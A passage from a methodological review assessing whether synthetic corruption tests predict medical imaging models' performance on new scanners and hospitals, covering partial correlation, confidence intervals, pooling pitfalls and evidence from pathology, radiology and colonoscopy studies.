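A model that is better in general tends to do better on every test. Corruption and external scores can therefore rise together even if robustness to blur is unrelated to robustness to a new scanner. The team already has the clean-test results, so a corruption test is only worth running if it adds information that those results lack.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call clean accuracy a confounder for this reason. The street-scene study *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* compares raw scores, which don't correct for clean accuracy. It reports a Pearson's r of 0.759 between average results on synthetic corruptions and results on real bad-weather images. But results on real fog correlated more strongly with results on synthetic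 frost (0.680) than with results on synthetic fog (0.349). This pattern is easier to explain if the scores mostly reflect which models are good overall than if each score measures resistance to one kind of weather.

*Partial correlation* removes the part that clean performance explains. It takes what is left of the corruption and external scores after a straight-line fit on the clean scores, and correlates the two sets of leftovers. The standard formula needs only the three ordinary correlations:

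partial r = [r(corruption, external) − r(corruption, clean) × r(clean, external)] ÷ √{[1 − r(corruption, clean)²] × [1 − r(clean, external)²]}

Suppose corruption and external scores correlate at 0.80, corruption and clean scores at 0.95, and clean and external scores at 0.82. A paper might well present the 0.80 as strong support for the corruption test. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.80 − 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.021, and the denominator is √(0.0975 × 0.3276) = 0.179. The partial correlation is therefore about 0.12, so nearly all of the 0.80 correlation is explained by the relationship of both scores to clean performance.

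When the corruption and clean scores are this similar, a small change in their correlation can change the result considerably. If their correlation were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the partial correlation in the invented example would be 0.25 instead of 0.12. The result also depends on the method of adjustment. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), a study of 172 dataset pairs, adjusted only the external accuracy for clean accuracy and left the other metric unadjusted. The same one-sided adjustment would reduce the invented 0.12 to 0.04.

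*Effective robustness*, which Taori and colleagues define, applies the adjustment to one model at a time:

effective robustness = external accuracy − external accuracy expected from the clean test

The expected accuracy comes from a line fitted to ordinary models, meaning those trained without any special technique for robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted the line after converting each accuracy a to ln[a ÷ (1 − a)], a scale on which a straight line worked well. They had 78 ordinary models, and five would be too few to produce a trustworthy line.

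They illustrate the idea with one model whose accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.75 on new images and another whose accuracy drops from 0.90 to 0.76. Suppose the line predicts 0.70 for the first and 0.78 for the second. The first model's effective robustness is then +0.05 and the second's is −0.02, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the new images.

This conflict occurs in practice. On a test made from video frames, Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberate tampering had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points, even though the same training techniques lowered accuracy on that test, by 8.5 points on average for one common network. Effective robustness is therefore a poor way to choose a model, but it helps to show whether a corruption test detects something the clean test misses. Taori and colleagues also found that effective robustness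 on corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24).

Correlating losses instead of scores can create a spurious correlation when clean accuracy differs across models, because both losses are measured from the same clean score. If clean, corrupted and external accuracy varied independently and by equal amounts across models, the two losses would still correlate at 0.5. Laugros and colleagues correlated losses, but noted that the models must have comparable clean accuracy. Partial correlation avoids the spurious correlation and gives the same result for scores and losses.

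### How far to trust a correlation from a few models

Published correlations often rest on a few dozen points, few enough for chance to move them a long way. The usual 95% interval for Pearson's r uses Fisher's transformation, which *Underestimation of Pearson's product moment correlation statistic* describes as the most common method. It converts r to a value z whose random error is roughly normal:

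z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

With N independent models, the limits are z ± 1.96 ÷ √(N − 3). The formula r = (e^(2z) − 1) ÷ (e^(2z) + 1) then converts each limit back to a correlation.

If 30 models give an r of 0.45, then z is 0.485 and the margin is 1.96 ÷ √27 = 0.377, so the limits for z are 0.108 and 0.862. Converted back to r, the interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.70. The relationship is probably real, but it could be anywhere from negligible to fairly strong.

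That calculation assumes 30 independent models. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* states that the pairs of values must be independent and come from one joint normal distribution. Researchers often train each network design several times with different seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training. Models that differ only in seed usually behave more alike than models with different designs. The 30 points behind Zhang and colleagues' correlations probably come from ten designs, each trained with three seeds.

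If each design counts as one independent unit, N is 10, the margin grows to 0.741, and the interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.84, which is consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The right interval lies between this interval and the earlier one, depending on how similar the seeds of one design are. By the same formula, the interval around an r of 0.45 excludes zero only with at least 20 independent models.

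Counting repeat measurements as separate observations can also change the correlation itself. In a simulated example from *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* (Saccenti, 2023), doing so lowered r from 0.91 to 0.76.

A partial correlation is even less certain because it also requires estimating the effect of clean performance. The standard adjustment replaces N − 3 with N − 4. Even with 30 independent models, the invented partial correlation of 0.12 has an interval from about −0.26 to 0.46. A small partial correlation therefore rarely proves that the corruption test adds nothing.

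A team can use the bootstrap to estimate how much tau or regret varies. This means repeatedly drawing designs at random with replacement, keeping all the seeds of a design together, and recalculating the result each time. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, uses a version that suits this problem. It compares two scores by how well each one's ranking matches the same external results, bootstraps the difference between the two taus, and recalculates that difference with each model left out in turn. If the corruption test beats the clean test only when one particular model is included, the result depends on that model and doesn't show that the corruption test is better in general.

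### Joining results from several scanner changes

With few models, it's tempting to gather more points by testing them on several scanner changes and putting everything on one plot. The resulting correlation can be very high even when the test ranks the models wrongly every time. Here is an invented case with three models and two scanner changes:

| Model | First change, predicted | First change, real | Second change, predicted | Second change, real |
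|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.09 | −0.11 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| Q | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| R | −0.11 | −0.09 | +0.02 | +0.04 |

Within each scanner change, the ranking is exactly backwards, with r and tau both −1. Across all six points, however, r is 0.97, because the test correctly predicts that the first change hurts every model and the second helps every model. The differences between scanner changes are much larger than the differences between models, so they outweigh the ranking errors in the pooled correlation.

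Saccenti gives the general formula. The combined correlation contains the relationships within the groups plus an extra term that depends only on the gap between the group averages. For two groups of equal size, that term is approximately:

(gap between the averages on one measure × gap on the other) ÷ (4 × the two overall standard deviations multiplied together)

Pooling groups can produce a strong correlation even when there is almost none within each group. In a simulation by Saccenti, two groups of 100 points each had correlations of 0.01 and 0.08, but the pooled correlation was 0.76. Pooling can also hide a relationship. In another of Saccenti's examples, two groups each had a correlation of 0.72, but the pooled correlation was 0.20.

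Rank correlation reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the table above, pooled tau is 0.2 because all nine pairs that compare different scanner changes count as correct. In a test of generated images, Stammel and colleagues pooled 18 models, nine for each direction of a scanner change, and got an r of 0.93 and a tau of 0.49. If every model lost performance in one direction and gained in the other, as the models did on average, then all 81 pairs across directions were correct, and a tau of 0.49 implies that only 33 of the 72 pairs within a direction were correct. They report no significance tests and caution that the pooled points are not fully independent.

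A high pooled correlation suggests that the test can separate harmful scanner changes from harmless ones, which is useful to a hospital buying a scanner for a model it already has. A team choosing between models for one hospital needs the rank correlation within each scanner change. It should calculate tau separately for each change and report every value in a table before averaging them. Wenzel and colleagues likewise calculated rank correlations for each dataset pair before averaging them. The table should also include the regret for each change.

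When each scanner change has too few models for a stable tau, a *repeated measures correlation* can combine the scanner changes without the pooling error. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, describe it as fitting parallel lines, one per group, which amounts to subtracting each group's average from its values before correlating them. For the invented table, it gives −1. A result near zero may mean that the slopes differ widely between groups or that no group has a relationship, so Bakdash and Marusich recommend also plotting the data and the lines.

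Averaging each model's results over all the sites before comparing the two tests is legitimate, but it measures whether the tests agree overall rather than at each site. *YourBench* (2025) compared eight language models on an established exam in seven subjects and on an automatically generated copy. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, results on the two exams correlated at r = 0.38. When results were averaged over subjects, the eight models ranked in exactly the same order on both exams. The average may be the right figure for a company that will sell one model to many hospitals, but a single hospital is more like one subject, so the average may not apply to it.

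### Similar models and noisy external tests

A low correlation doesn't always mean that the corruption test is bad. If the models barely differ, or the external test is small, chance can reorder them even when the corruption test has them right. Suppose the corruption score tracks true external performance perfectly. The highest correlation a study can then expect to see is roughly:

s ÷ √(s² + e²)

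Here s is the standard deviation of the models' true external performance and e is the standard deviation of the noise in the external test. Only noise that differs between models lowers the correlation, so testing every model on the same patients helps. If e is 0.02 AUC, a perfect corruption test would show a correlation of about 0.89 when s is 0.04, 0.71 when s is 0.02, and 0.45 when s is 0.01.

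Claßen and colleagues' results show that the ranking of similar models can depend on tiny differences in performance and on the choice of metric. They took ResNet-18 networks pretrained on different image collections, trained them further on medical tasks, and ranked them by test performance. On blood-cell images, every network had an AUC of at least 0.99, so tiny differences decided the order. On breast ultrasound, with only 156 test images, the network pretrained on colon tissue tied with three others for second place by accuracy, at 0.859, but came eleventh by AUC. Because the accuracy and AUC rankings differed, no corruption score could match both.

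In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) asked when a ranking of small language models carries over to larger ones. The ratio of the spread of scores on a benchmark to the noise in them predicted this with a correlation of 0.79, while neither spread nor noise predicted it well alone.

Researchers can estimate the highest tau they could expect. *BenchBrowser* (2026), also about language models, repeatedly draws smaller samples from the reference test and measures how well they reproduce its ranking. For an external test, researchers can randomly split the patients into two halves, rank the models on each half, and calculate tau between the two rankings. If that tau is only 0.5, a tau of 0.4 between the corruption test and the external test is close to the highest they could expect. This estimate is a little too low because the full external test is more reliable than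 either half.

More test data eventually separates the models, but those that perform similarly take the most data to separate. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, derives mathematically that as two benchmarks grow, the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart determines how fast the remaining disagreement between the benchmarks disappears. Choosing the wrong model from such a pair also matters least, because the two perform almost equally well.

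Adding an outdated network that does badly on every test raises the correlation without helping anyone choose between the good models. The pneumonia team's five models are almost tied on the clean test, so a correlation from dozens of networks of very different quality will probably overstate how well a corruption test can rank those five.

### Checking a published claim

These questions will catch most of the problems in a claim that corruption scores predict performance elsewhere:

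1. How well does the clean test predict the same external results? Without that figure, a high correlation for the corruption test means little.
2. Does the correlation use scores or losses? If it uses losses, check that the models had similar clean performance.
3. How many different designs are there, once seeds and other near-copies count as one? Recalculate Fisher's interval with that number.
4. Do the points come from more than one hospital or scanner change? If so, look for the rank correlation within each.
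5. Are the models as similar to each other as the ones you are choosing between?
6. How well would the external test reproduce its own ranking with other patients from the same place?
7. How much external performance would you have lost by installing the model with the best corruption score, and how much with the best clean score?

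## Results from pathology, chest X-ray and mammography

Few medical studies have scored the same models on both corrupted images and images from elsewhere, and only some of those report how well the two sets of results agree. The reported agreement ranged from weak for chest X-rays from another make of scanner, to moderate for cervical cells from new hospitals, to very close for colonoscopy images.

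### Cells and tissue from new patients

The pathology benchmark by Zhang and colleagues provides the most direct support for corruption scores. They trained ten convolutional networks, which recognise images by building up small local patterns, on both datasets, PatchCamelyon and LocalTCT. The LocalTCT task is to sort cervical cells into one normal and five abnormal types. On that dataset they also trained three vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image. They trained each design with three random seeds.

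They then compared each model's error rate on a separate test set with its error rates on clean images and on corrupted copies of those images. The table gives Pearson's r for each comparison.

| Dataset | Source of the test images | r between clean error and test error | r between corrupted error and test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCamelyon | New slides from the same two hospitals | 0.37 | 0.51 |
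| LocalTCT | More than six new hospitals | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the figures −0.02 and 0.45 to PatchCamelyon in their introduction but to LocalTCT in their results section. The mix-up matters because only LocalTCT tests models at new hospitals.

If the errors follow a joint normal distribution, an r of 0.45 means that two tests rank about 65% of model pairs in the same order. So on LocalTCT, the clean test was no better than chance at predicting which of two models would make fewer errors at the new hospitals, while the corruption test was right about two-thirds of the time. On PatchCamelyon, accuracy rose only from about 62% with the clean test to 67% with the corruption test.

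The gain on LocalTCT could still be due to chance. The interval around 0.45 includes zero if each of the ten convolutional designs counts only once. A standard significance test for comparing two correlations that share a variable estimates how often chance would produce a gap as wide as the one between −0.02 and 0.45. The estimate is about 1.5% with 30 independent models and about 22% with ten, and the right figure lies somewhere between. On PatchCamelyon, the estimates are 43% with 30 models and 69% with ten, so chance could easily explain the gap in either case. These figures assume that clean and corrupted error correlate at about 0.45, as they do in the published averages for the ten convolutional networks on both datasets.

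The clean test probably did so badly on LocalTCT because most of the models had similar scores. Eight of the ten convolutional networks had clean error rates between 12.6% and 13.5%, close enough that a different seed could reorder some of them. On corrupted images, the same eight ranged from 26.4% to 31.6%. A test that produces larger differences between models has a better chance of ranking them correctly, provided that whatever causes those differences also matters at the new hospitals.

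A single design may account for much of the correlation. EfficientNet-B7's error on corrupted images was two percentage points below that of any other convolutional network, so its three seeds probably sit together at one end of the plot. If it also did well at the new hospitals, those three points could raise r considerably. Zhang and colleagues do not list each network's test error, so readers can't check this or calculate the regret from choosing a network by corruption score. The LocalTCT plot may also leave out the transformers, since its caption gives 30 points and 13 designs with three seeds each would make 39.

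Training length also affected the corruption score. When training continued past 4,000 iterations, error on corrupted images rose by one or two percentage points, although error on clean images had levelled off. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early. They don't report whether error at the new hospitals also rose, which would have helped show whether the corruption test had detected a real weakness.

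They conclude that their benchmark "can be used to estimate which model has better generalization ability". The LocalTCT result supports a weaker claim. When models are nearly tied on the clean test, their scores on corrupted images may help a team choose between them, but the team would still pick the worse of two models about a third of the time.

### A change of scanner

Stammel and colleagues tested generic corruptions against a narrower change. They matched the patients in their clean and external test sets, so the main known difference between the sets was the equipment.

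The chest X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection of more than 160,000 images, and the task was to detect pneumonia. Stammel and colleagues used three designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) with three random seeds each. They trained nine models on images from Philips scanners and nine on images from IDC scanners, then tested each model on images from the other make. For mammography, they used EMBED, a collection of over 290,000 images, and trained nine models on images from one machine to sort breasts into four density categories. They then tested these models on images from three other machines: the Senograph 2000D, the Lorad Selenia and the Clearview CSm.

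The generic corruptions were gamma correction (1.7), higher contrast (1.7 times), higher brightness (1.5 times), sharpening (2.5 times) and Gaussian blur (spread of 1.5 pixels). Stammel and colleagues compared the performance change from each corruption with the real change on the new scanner.

For the two chest X-ray scanners, sharpening was the best of the five corruptions, with an r of 0.30 and a tau of 0.13. This tau means that the two tests ranked about 57% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. Even this slightly overstates how useful the score would be in practice, because a team would have to know in advance to choose sharpening.

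The corruptions also did poorly on the loss and size claims. Performance fell substantially when models trained on IDC images moved to Philips images, and all five corruptions understated the fall. None of them reflected the rise in the other direction. This table gives the average gap between the predicted and real changes, in average precision for the chest X-rays and in AUC for the mammograms:

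| Corruption | Philips | IDC | 2000D | Lorad | Clearview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| Contrast | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Brightness | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| Sharpening | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.017 |
| Blur | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

The synthetic corruptions predicted almost no loss on any of the mammography machines. The errors were small for the Lorad because models lost almost nothing on it, and a forecast of no change would have done about as well. On the 2000D, where models lost much more, the forecasts were wrong by 0.033 to 0.040 AUC.

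The generic corruptions could hardly have predicted the loss correctly for all three machines. Each corruption alters the clean test images in the same way whichever machine the hospital is about to buy, so it gives each model one predicted loss. If the real losses differ between machines, a prediction that fits one machine well will fit another badly. Gamma correction had the smallest error of the five corruptions on the 2000D and the Clearview but the largest on the Lorad, which would happen if it predicted a slightly larger loss than the others did. Stammel and colleagues do not give correlations for the individual corruptions in mammography. They report only that these were weaker than the correlations for their own method, which generates images as if from the target scanner.

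They also changed the patients instead of the scanner, by training on images of one sex and testing on the other. The best generic corruptions reached an r of about 0.47 and a tau of up to 0.36. When scanner and sex changed together, sharpening reached an r of 0.44 and a tau of 0.43. It's odd that blur or contrast ranked models better when the patients changed than when the scanner did, since neither resembles a change of sex. The higher figures may reflect general properties of the models, or differences between the pooled groups, more than how realistically the corruptions imitate the change. For models tested on images of women from IDC scanners, the corruptions' average errors in average precision were 0.083 to 0.122, the largest in the study.

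This study's results may not apply to every corruption score. Stammel and colleagues describe their five corruptions as representative examples and "not exhaustive performance-prediction methods". They scored each corruption separately and at only one strength, so a balanced average over many types and severities might predict failures better. The models had also trained on blurred images and images with altered colours, which may have made them unusually resistant to some of the test corruptions and kept the predicted losses small.

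The external results were noisy too. The matched sets contained only 121 pneumonia images from Philips scanners and 153 from IDC scanners, so chance could reorder similar models, which would lower any method's tau. But this noise doesn't explain why the corruptions didn't show a rise that was clear on average.

### Telling strong models from weak ones

A corruption test might identify poor models even if it cannot rank similar ones. Yajnik and colleagues provide some support for this in pathology. They compared twelve foundation models with two older convolutional networks, ResNet18 and ResNet50, on four collections of tissue patches. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a simple final layer to detect tumours, so differences in the results mostly come from the pretrained networks.

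The eleven corruptions included noise, blur, compression, rotation and stain changes. Unlike most corruption benchmarks, this one searches for the setting that harms the model most on each image, within a limit that is raised step by step. The score is the average AUC over these steps. For noise, brightness and compression, it was only about 0.4 to 0.6. Ordinary noise would rarely push the AUC below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, but a search for the most harmful noise can. The scores therefore partly measure resistance to deliberate tampering, which is unlikely at a new hospital.

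For the second test, Yajnik and colleagues grouped images that looked alike to a neural network, trained on four-fifths of the groups and tested on the rest. They repeated this until every group had served as the test set, and measured how far AUC fell compared with an ordinary random split. They name these models as ahead or behind on the two tests:

| | Corruption test | Test on dissimilar images |
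|---|---|---|
| Ahead | EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2, Phikon v2 | Virchow2, UNI2, H-Optimus-0, H-Optimus-1 |
| Behind | Hibou-B, Hibou-L, Phikon v1, both ResNets | Hibou, Phikon, both ResNets |

The corruption test and the test on dissimilar images agree fairly well on which models to avoid, but less well on which are best. Models that held up well on dissimilar images lost about 0.07 AUC on average, while those that did badly lost as much as 0.36. The two H-Optimus models, each with more than a billion parameters, did no better than mid-sized models under corruption and sometimes did worse, but they were among the steadiest on dissimilar images. EXAONEPath led under corruption, but Yajnik and colleagues do not name it among the steadiest on dissimilar images. They also don't specify which version of Phikon did badly on those images, which matters because version 2 was among the leaders under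 corruption.

Sharing two of four leading models is weak evidence that the tests agree, because two unrelated rankings of twelve models would have at least two of their top four in common about 41% of the time. This figure assumes that the four models named for each test were its top four. Yajnik and colleagues report no correlation between the tests. Comparing the results directly would also need care, because the corruption score is an absolute AUC and the other result is a loss of AUC.

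The bigger problem is that the groups are not hospitals, and they may differ in tissue type or tumour growth as well as in stain or scanner. Yajnik and colleagues argue that the split imitates variation between centres. They did not check it against a real change of centre, even though one of their collections, PANDA, contains slides from more than one centre. The average loss ranged from 0.02 AUC on one collection to 0.23 on PanNuke. They attribute the large loss on PanNuke to patients and slides that appear on both sides of the ordinary split, which would make the starting AUC too high.

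Islam and colleagues tested their chest X-ray models on images from a second hospital, where two models that differed clearly under synthetic corruption performed almost equally. At a fixed cut-off, their vision transformer's detection and false-alarm rates changed much less under corruption than their DenseNet's. On unaltered X-rays from the second hospital's dataset, MIMIC-CXR, the two models' AUCs differed by no more than 0.01 in any patient group, for either "no finding" or pleural effusion.

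They also trained the transformer without pretraining it on ImageNet photographs. This made it much less robust to the corruptions but lowered its AUC at the second hospital by at most 0.02. A team that used the corruptions to choose between the two versions would therefore have gained very little at that hospital, at least in AUC.

AUC may be the wrong measure for judging that choice, because it doesn't depend on a cut-off and the models differed under corruption mainly at a fixed cut-off. F1 depends on the cut-off, and combines the share of sick patients a model detects with the share of its positive results that are correct. At the second hospital, F1 also differed by at most 0.02 between the transformer and the DenseNet in the groups for which Islam and colleagues give both figures. They also repeated the corruptions on the MIMIC-CXR images and found fluctuations similar to those on CheXpert.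 Sensitivity to corruption was therefore a fairly stable property of each model, but the models still performed similarly on ordinary images from the second hospital.

In their skin lesion experiment, the transformer was again steadier under corruption and also had a higher AUC across five sites. But the training and test sets both included images from all five sites, so the experiment did not test performance at a new clinic.

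### The closest agreement, in colonoscopy

The highest correlations come from *DepthPolyp* (Wu, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a study whose purpose was to promote a new model for outlining bowel polyps. The study compared this model with a range of others using the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by a model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

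Wu and colleagues trained every model on artificially degraded images from the Kvasir collection. All the images had motion blur and altered brightness and contrast, and many also had bright reflections, compression or fog. They then tested the models on clean and degraded Kvasir images and on two collections from elsewhere, ClinicDB and ColonDB. They also tested 13 of the models on 273 images from five PolypGen video sequences, which they picked for their real motion blur and severe reflections.

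They do not report how well the rankings agree, but the published scores are enough to calculate it. The table below gives Spearman's rho for the 13 models with results on every test. Its last two columns leave out one model, SegFormer-B0.

| External images | Corrupted Kvasir | Clean Kvasir | Corrupted, 12 models | Clean, 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolypGen | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
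| ClinicDB | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| ColonDB | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

These correlations are high partly because the models are very unequal. On clean Kvasir images, the weakest, MedT, scored 0.50 and the best scored 0.90, a gap almost any test would detect. The corruption test's lead over the clean test depends heavily on SegFormer-B0, which came first on clean images but fifth on all three external sets. Without that model, the lead shrinks to between 0.01 and 0.03.

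The comparison among the five leading models is more relevant to a close decision, because their clean scores were all between 0.884 and 0.896. On PolypGen, the corruption test ordered nine of their ten pairs correctly, and the clean test ordered only three. On ClinicDB and ColonDB, the counts were eight and four. A team choosing by clean score would have installed SegFormer-B0, which scored 0.634 on PolypGen. The best model scored 0.679, so the regret was 0.045. Had the team chosen by corruption score, it would have installed the best model, which was Wu and colleagues' own. They designed it with these degradations in mind, but without it the regret is still lower for the corruption choice (0.005) than for the clean choice (0.042).

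This is the best result for the ranking claim in any of these studies, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Wu and colleagues selected the external video because it had the same kinds of defects as the corruption test. Five sequences also provide far less independent evidence than 273 separate patients would. Training on the test corruptions is less of a problem than usual because every model received the same training, so none had a special advantage. However, the results may not carry over to models trained on clean images, which lost far more accuracy when Wu and colleagues degraded the test images.

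### Studies that ran both tests without comparing them

Several other studies ran both kinds of test, or nearly did, but don't show whether one predicts the other. Some compared too few models. *Stage-Aware Swin-Enhanced nnU-Net v2 for Robust Polyp Segmentation*, for example, tested two models on six corruptions and on all 612 images in ClinicDB. With only two models to rank, a test with no predictive value would get the order right half the time.

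Ties between models are no more informative, because they are consistent with both a useful corruption test and one that cannot separate models at all. *Will Transformers change gastrointestinal endoscopic image analysis?* compared convolutional networks with transformers for finding early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet's lining. The test data came from 998 patients and included two external sets and a separate robustness set. Transformers were about as good as convolutional networks under corruption and about as good or slightly better on new data.

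In other cases the external task differs too much from the training task. Tapias Gomez, Rangnekar and colleagues (2024), in *Swin transformers are robust to distribution and concept drift*, trained four networks to recognise rectal cancer in endoscopy images. They simulated colour changes, then tested whether the networks could detect precancerous or harmless polyps in public colonoscopy images. A drop in performance on those images could come from the new camera or the new disease, and colour changes imitate only a change of camera.

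Researchers could probably make a comparison in brain MRI with data they already have. In *ROOD-MRI*, Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) applied 11 corruptions, including motion, uneven brightness and noise typical of MRI, to brain scans at five severities. They compared a U-Net, the standard convolutional design for outlining structures, with a version that uses a transformer. On clean scans, the U-Net had a Dice score of 0.96 for the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and the transformer version had 0.97. In an average that also covered corrupted scans and gave milder corruptions more weight, the scores were 0.88 and 0.91.

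Of the 132 people in the ventricle test set, 50 came from a study that had supplied no training scans, as did 53 of the 159 in the test set for outlining small areas of damage in the brain's white matter. The results tables pool these people with those from studies that had supplied training scans. Separating the two groups would show whether the transformer's advantage under corruption carries over to the unseen study. However, this would compare only two designs, and the 50 people in the ventricle set all had severe white matter damage, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the scanner. Boone and colleagues also point out that the field lacks measurements of how much scans vary between sites, so they had to set the corruption severities by eye, guided by their experience of studies at several sites.

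Two other MRI studies used corruption tests to show that a new method is robust. *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation* (2025) simulated increasing head motion in 120 infant scans and separately tested 30 scans from external sites. *Any-to-All MRI Synthesis* (2026) applied four corruptions at three strengths to images from one internal and two external datasets, and found that its model outperformed its competitors in every case. This suggests that the model's lead under corruption does not depend on where the images came from, but it leaves open whether corrupted images from the internal dataset could have predicted the results on unaltered images from the external ones.

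In dermatology, *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* aimed to create a substitute for testing melanoma models at individual clinics. Simple changes such as rotating the photograph led to false positive or false negative results for 6.5% to 22% of lesions, depending on the test dataset. Predictions also varied between repeated photographs taken in the same setting. These results are good reason to distrust a model whose only supporting evidence is a high AUC, but they don't establish that the models most sensitive to rotation would do worst at a new clinic.

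### The evidence side by side

The table covers the studies with enough results to compare the two tests, at least roughly.

| Study and task | Models | Corruptions | Real change | Agreement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, cervical cells | 10 to 13 designs, 3 seeds each | 9 types, 5 severities | More than six new hospitals | r = 0.45 (clean test: −0.02) | Few independent designs |
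| Zhang and colleagues, lymph-node tissue | 10 designs, 3 seeds each | 9 types, 5 severities | New slides from the same hospitals | r = 0.51 (clean test: 0.37) | Not an external test |
| Stammel and colleagues, pneumonia on chest X-rays | 3 designs, 3 seeds each, for each of 2 training scanners | 5 types, 1 strength | Another make of scanner | At best r = 0.30 and tau = 0.13 | No combined corruption score |
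| Stammel and colleagues, breast density | 3 designs, 3 seeds each | 5 types, 1 strength | Three other mammography machines | Average error of 0.004 to 0.006 AUC on the Lorad, 0.033 to 0.040 on the 2000D | No correlations for individual corruptions |
| Yajnik and colleagues, tumours in tissue patches | 12 foundation models, 2 ResNets | 11 types, most harmful settings | Groups of dissimilar images | Similar weak models, partly different leaders | No hospital held out, no correlation |
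| Islam and colleagues, chest X-rays | DenseNet and vision transformer | 5 types, 6 severities | Another hospital | Clear difference under corruption, at most 0.01 AUC outside | Only one pair of models |
| Wu and colleagues, bowel polyps | 13 designs | 8 types in random combinations | Blurred video and two other collections | rho = 0.96 to 0.98 (clean test: 0.88 to 0.91) | Very unequal models, video chosen for its blur and glare |

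## Whether corruption scores add anything to ordinary test accuracy

A corruption score is useful only if adding it to clean-test accuracy improves predictions of a model's performance at a new hospital. The medical studies that measured both are too small to show whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from much larger studies of everyday images.

### 31,000 networks and 172 pairs of datasets

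Wenzel and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet, as many medical classifiers are, trained them further on one dataset, and tested them on another with the same labels. The 36 datasets covered ten tasks, such as recognising household objects in photographs and clip art, or finding tumours in tissue from different hospitals. Matching each training dataset with the others in its task gave 172 pairs. The researchers also varied the augmentation, the length of training, the amount of data and how much of the network they retrained, which produced more than 31,000 networks.

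For the corruption test, they applied 17 types of corruption at five severities to the clean test images. Within each pair of datasets, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the error on the external images. They then averaged the correlations, weighting the ten tasks equally. Without that weighting, computer-generated pictures of car interiors, which account for 90 of the 172 pairs, would have dominated the result.

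| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean error and external error | 0.49 |
| Corrupted error and external error | 0.44 |
| Clean error and corrupted error | 0.68 |
| Corrupted error and the part of external error that clean error does not explain | 0.01 |

On its own, corrupted error looks almost as useful as clean error for predicting external error. For the last row, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a line in each pair that predicted external error from clean error, then correlated corrupted error with the line's residuals. The correlation was close to zero on average. If two networks had the same clean error, knowing which did better on corrupted images did not help, on average, to predict which would do better on the external ones.

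The figure of 0.01 is less precise than it looks. The formula for partial correlation, which adjusts both scores for clean error, gives about 0.17 when applied to the other three averages. This is only a rough check, because the formula does not strictly hold for averages over many datasets, but 0.17 is also small.

The average could also hide variation, since a corruption test that helped in half the tasks and misled in the other half would average out near zero. Wenzel and colleagues also compared networks of very different quality, including some with only the final layer retrained. Clean error separates such networks easily, but it is less informative for a team whose models are nearly tied.

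There was one exception, *calibration*, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A network's calibration on corrupted images predicted its calibration on external images considerably better than its calibration on clean images did. A hospital that plans to act on a model's probabilities, for example by sending every patient above 20% for a scan, may therefore find a corruption test useful even if it doesn't help rank models by accuracy.

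### A component that corruption results lack

Wenzel and colleagues also looked for the reason with a *factor analysis*, which tries to explain many measurements with a few hidden quantities called factors. It approximates each measurement as a weighted sum:

measurement ≈ (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + …

The weights, or loadings, lie between −1 and 1. Because the factors in this analysis were uncorrelated, the square of a loading is the share of a measurement's variation that the factor explains. For a measurement with loadings of 0.9 and 0.1, the first factor would explain 81% of the variation and the second would explain 1%.

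The analysis reduced 16 measurements, including error and calibration on clean, corrupted and external images, to four factors. The first accounted for most of the error on clean and corrupted images and also contributed heavily to external error. The second contributed to almost every measurement on external images and to almost no others. The other two mostly reflected calibration and a measure of how differently a model treats subgroups of images. Corrupted error had nearly the same loadings as clean error, so testing on corrupted images gave much the same information as testing on clean ones.

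The second factor may reflect the datasets rather than the models, because the analysis pooled networks trained on different datasets, some harder than others. Part of the first factor is probably the difficulty of the original images, and part of the second is probably how much the external images differ from them. Wenzel and colleagues avoided this pooling by calculating correlations within each pair, so those correlations are better evidence for a team choosing between models.

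### Other real images predicted best

The best predictor of a network's error on one external dataset was its error on other external datasets. To predict the error on sketches of a network trained on photographs, for example, Wenzel and colleagues would average its error on cartoons and paintings. This average still added substantial information after they adjusted for clean error, and they call it the most reliable of the model-selection methods they tried. They conclude that corruptions "should not be used as a substitute" for external datasets.

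In medicine, the equivalent would be to choose a model for hospital D using labelled images from hospitals B and C. The study did not test this because the method needs at least two external datasets per task. Four of the ten tasks had only one, including the only task with images from different hospitals. The evidence for the advantage of real images therefore comes from sketches, paintings, product photographs, car interiors and wildlife cameras.

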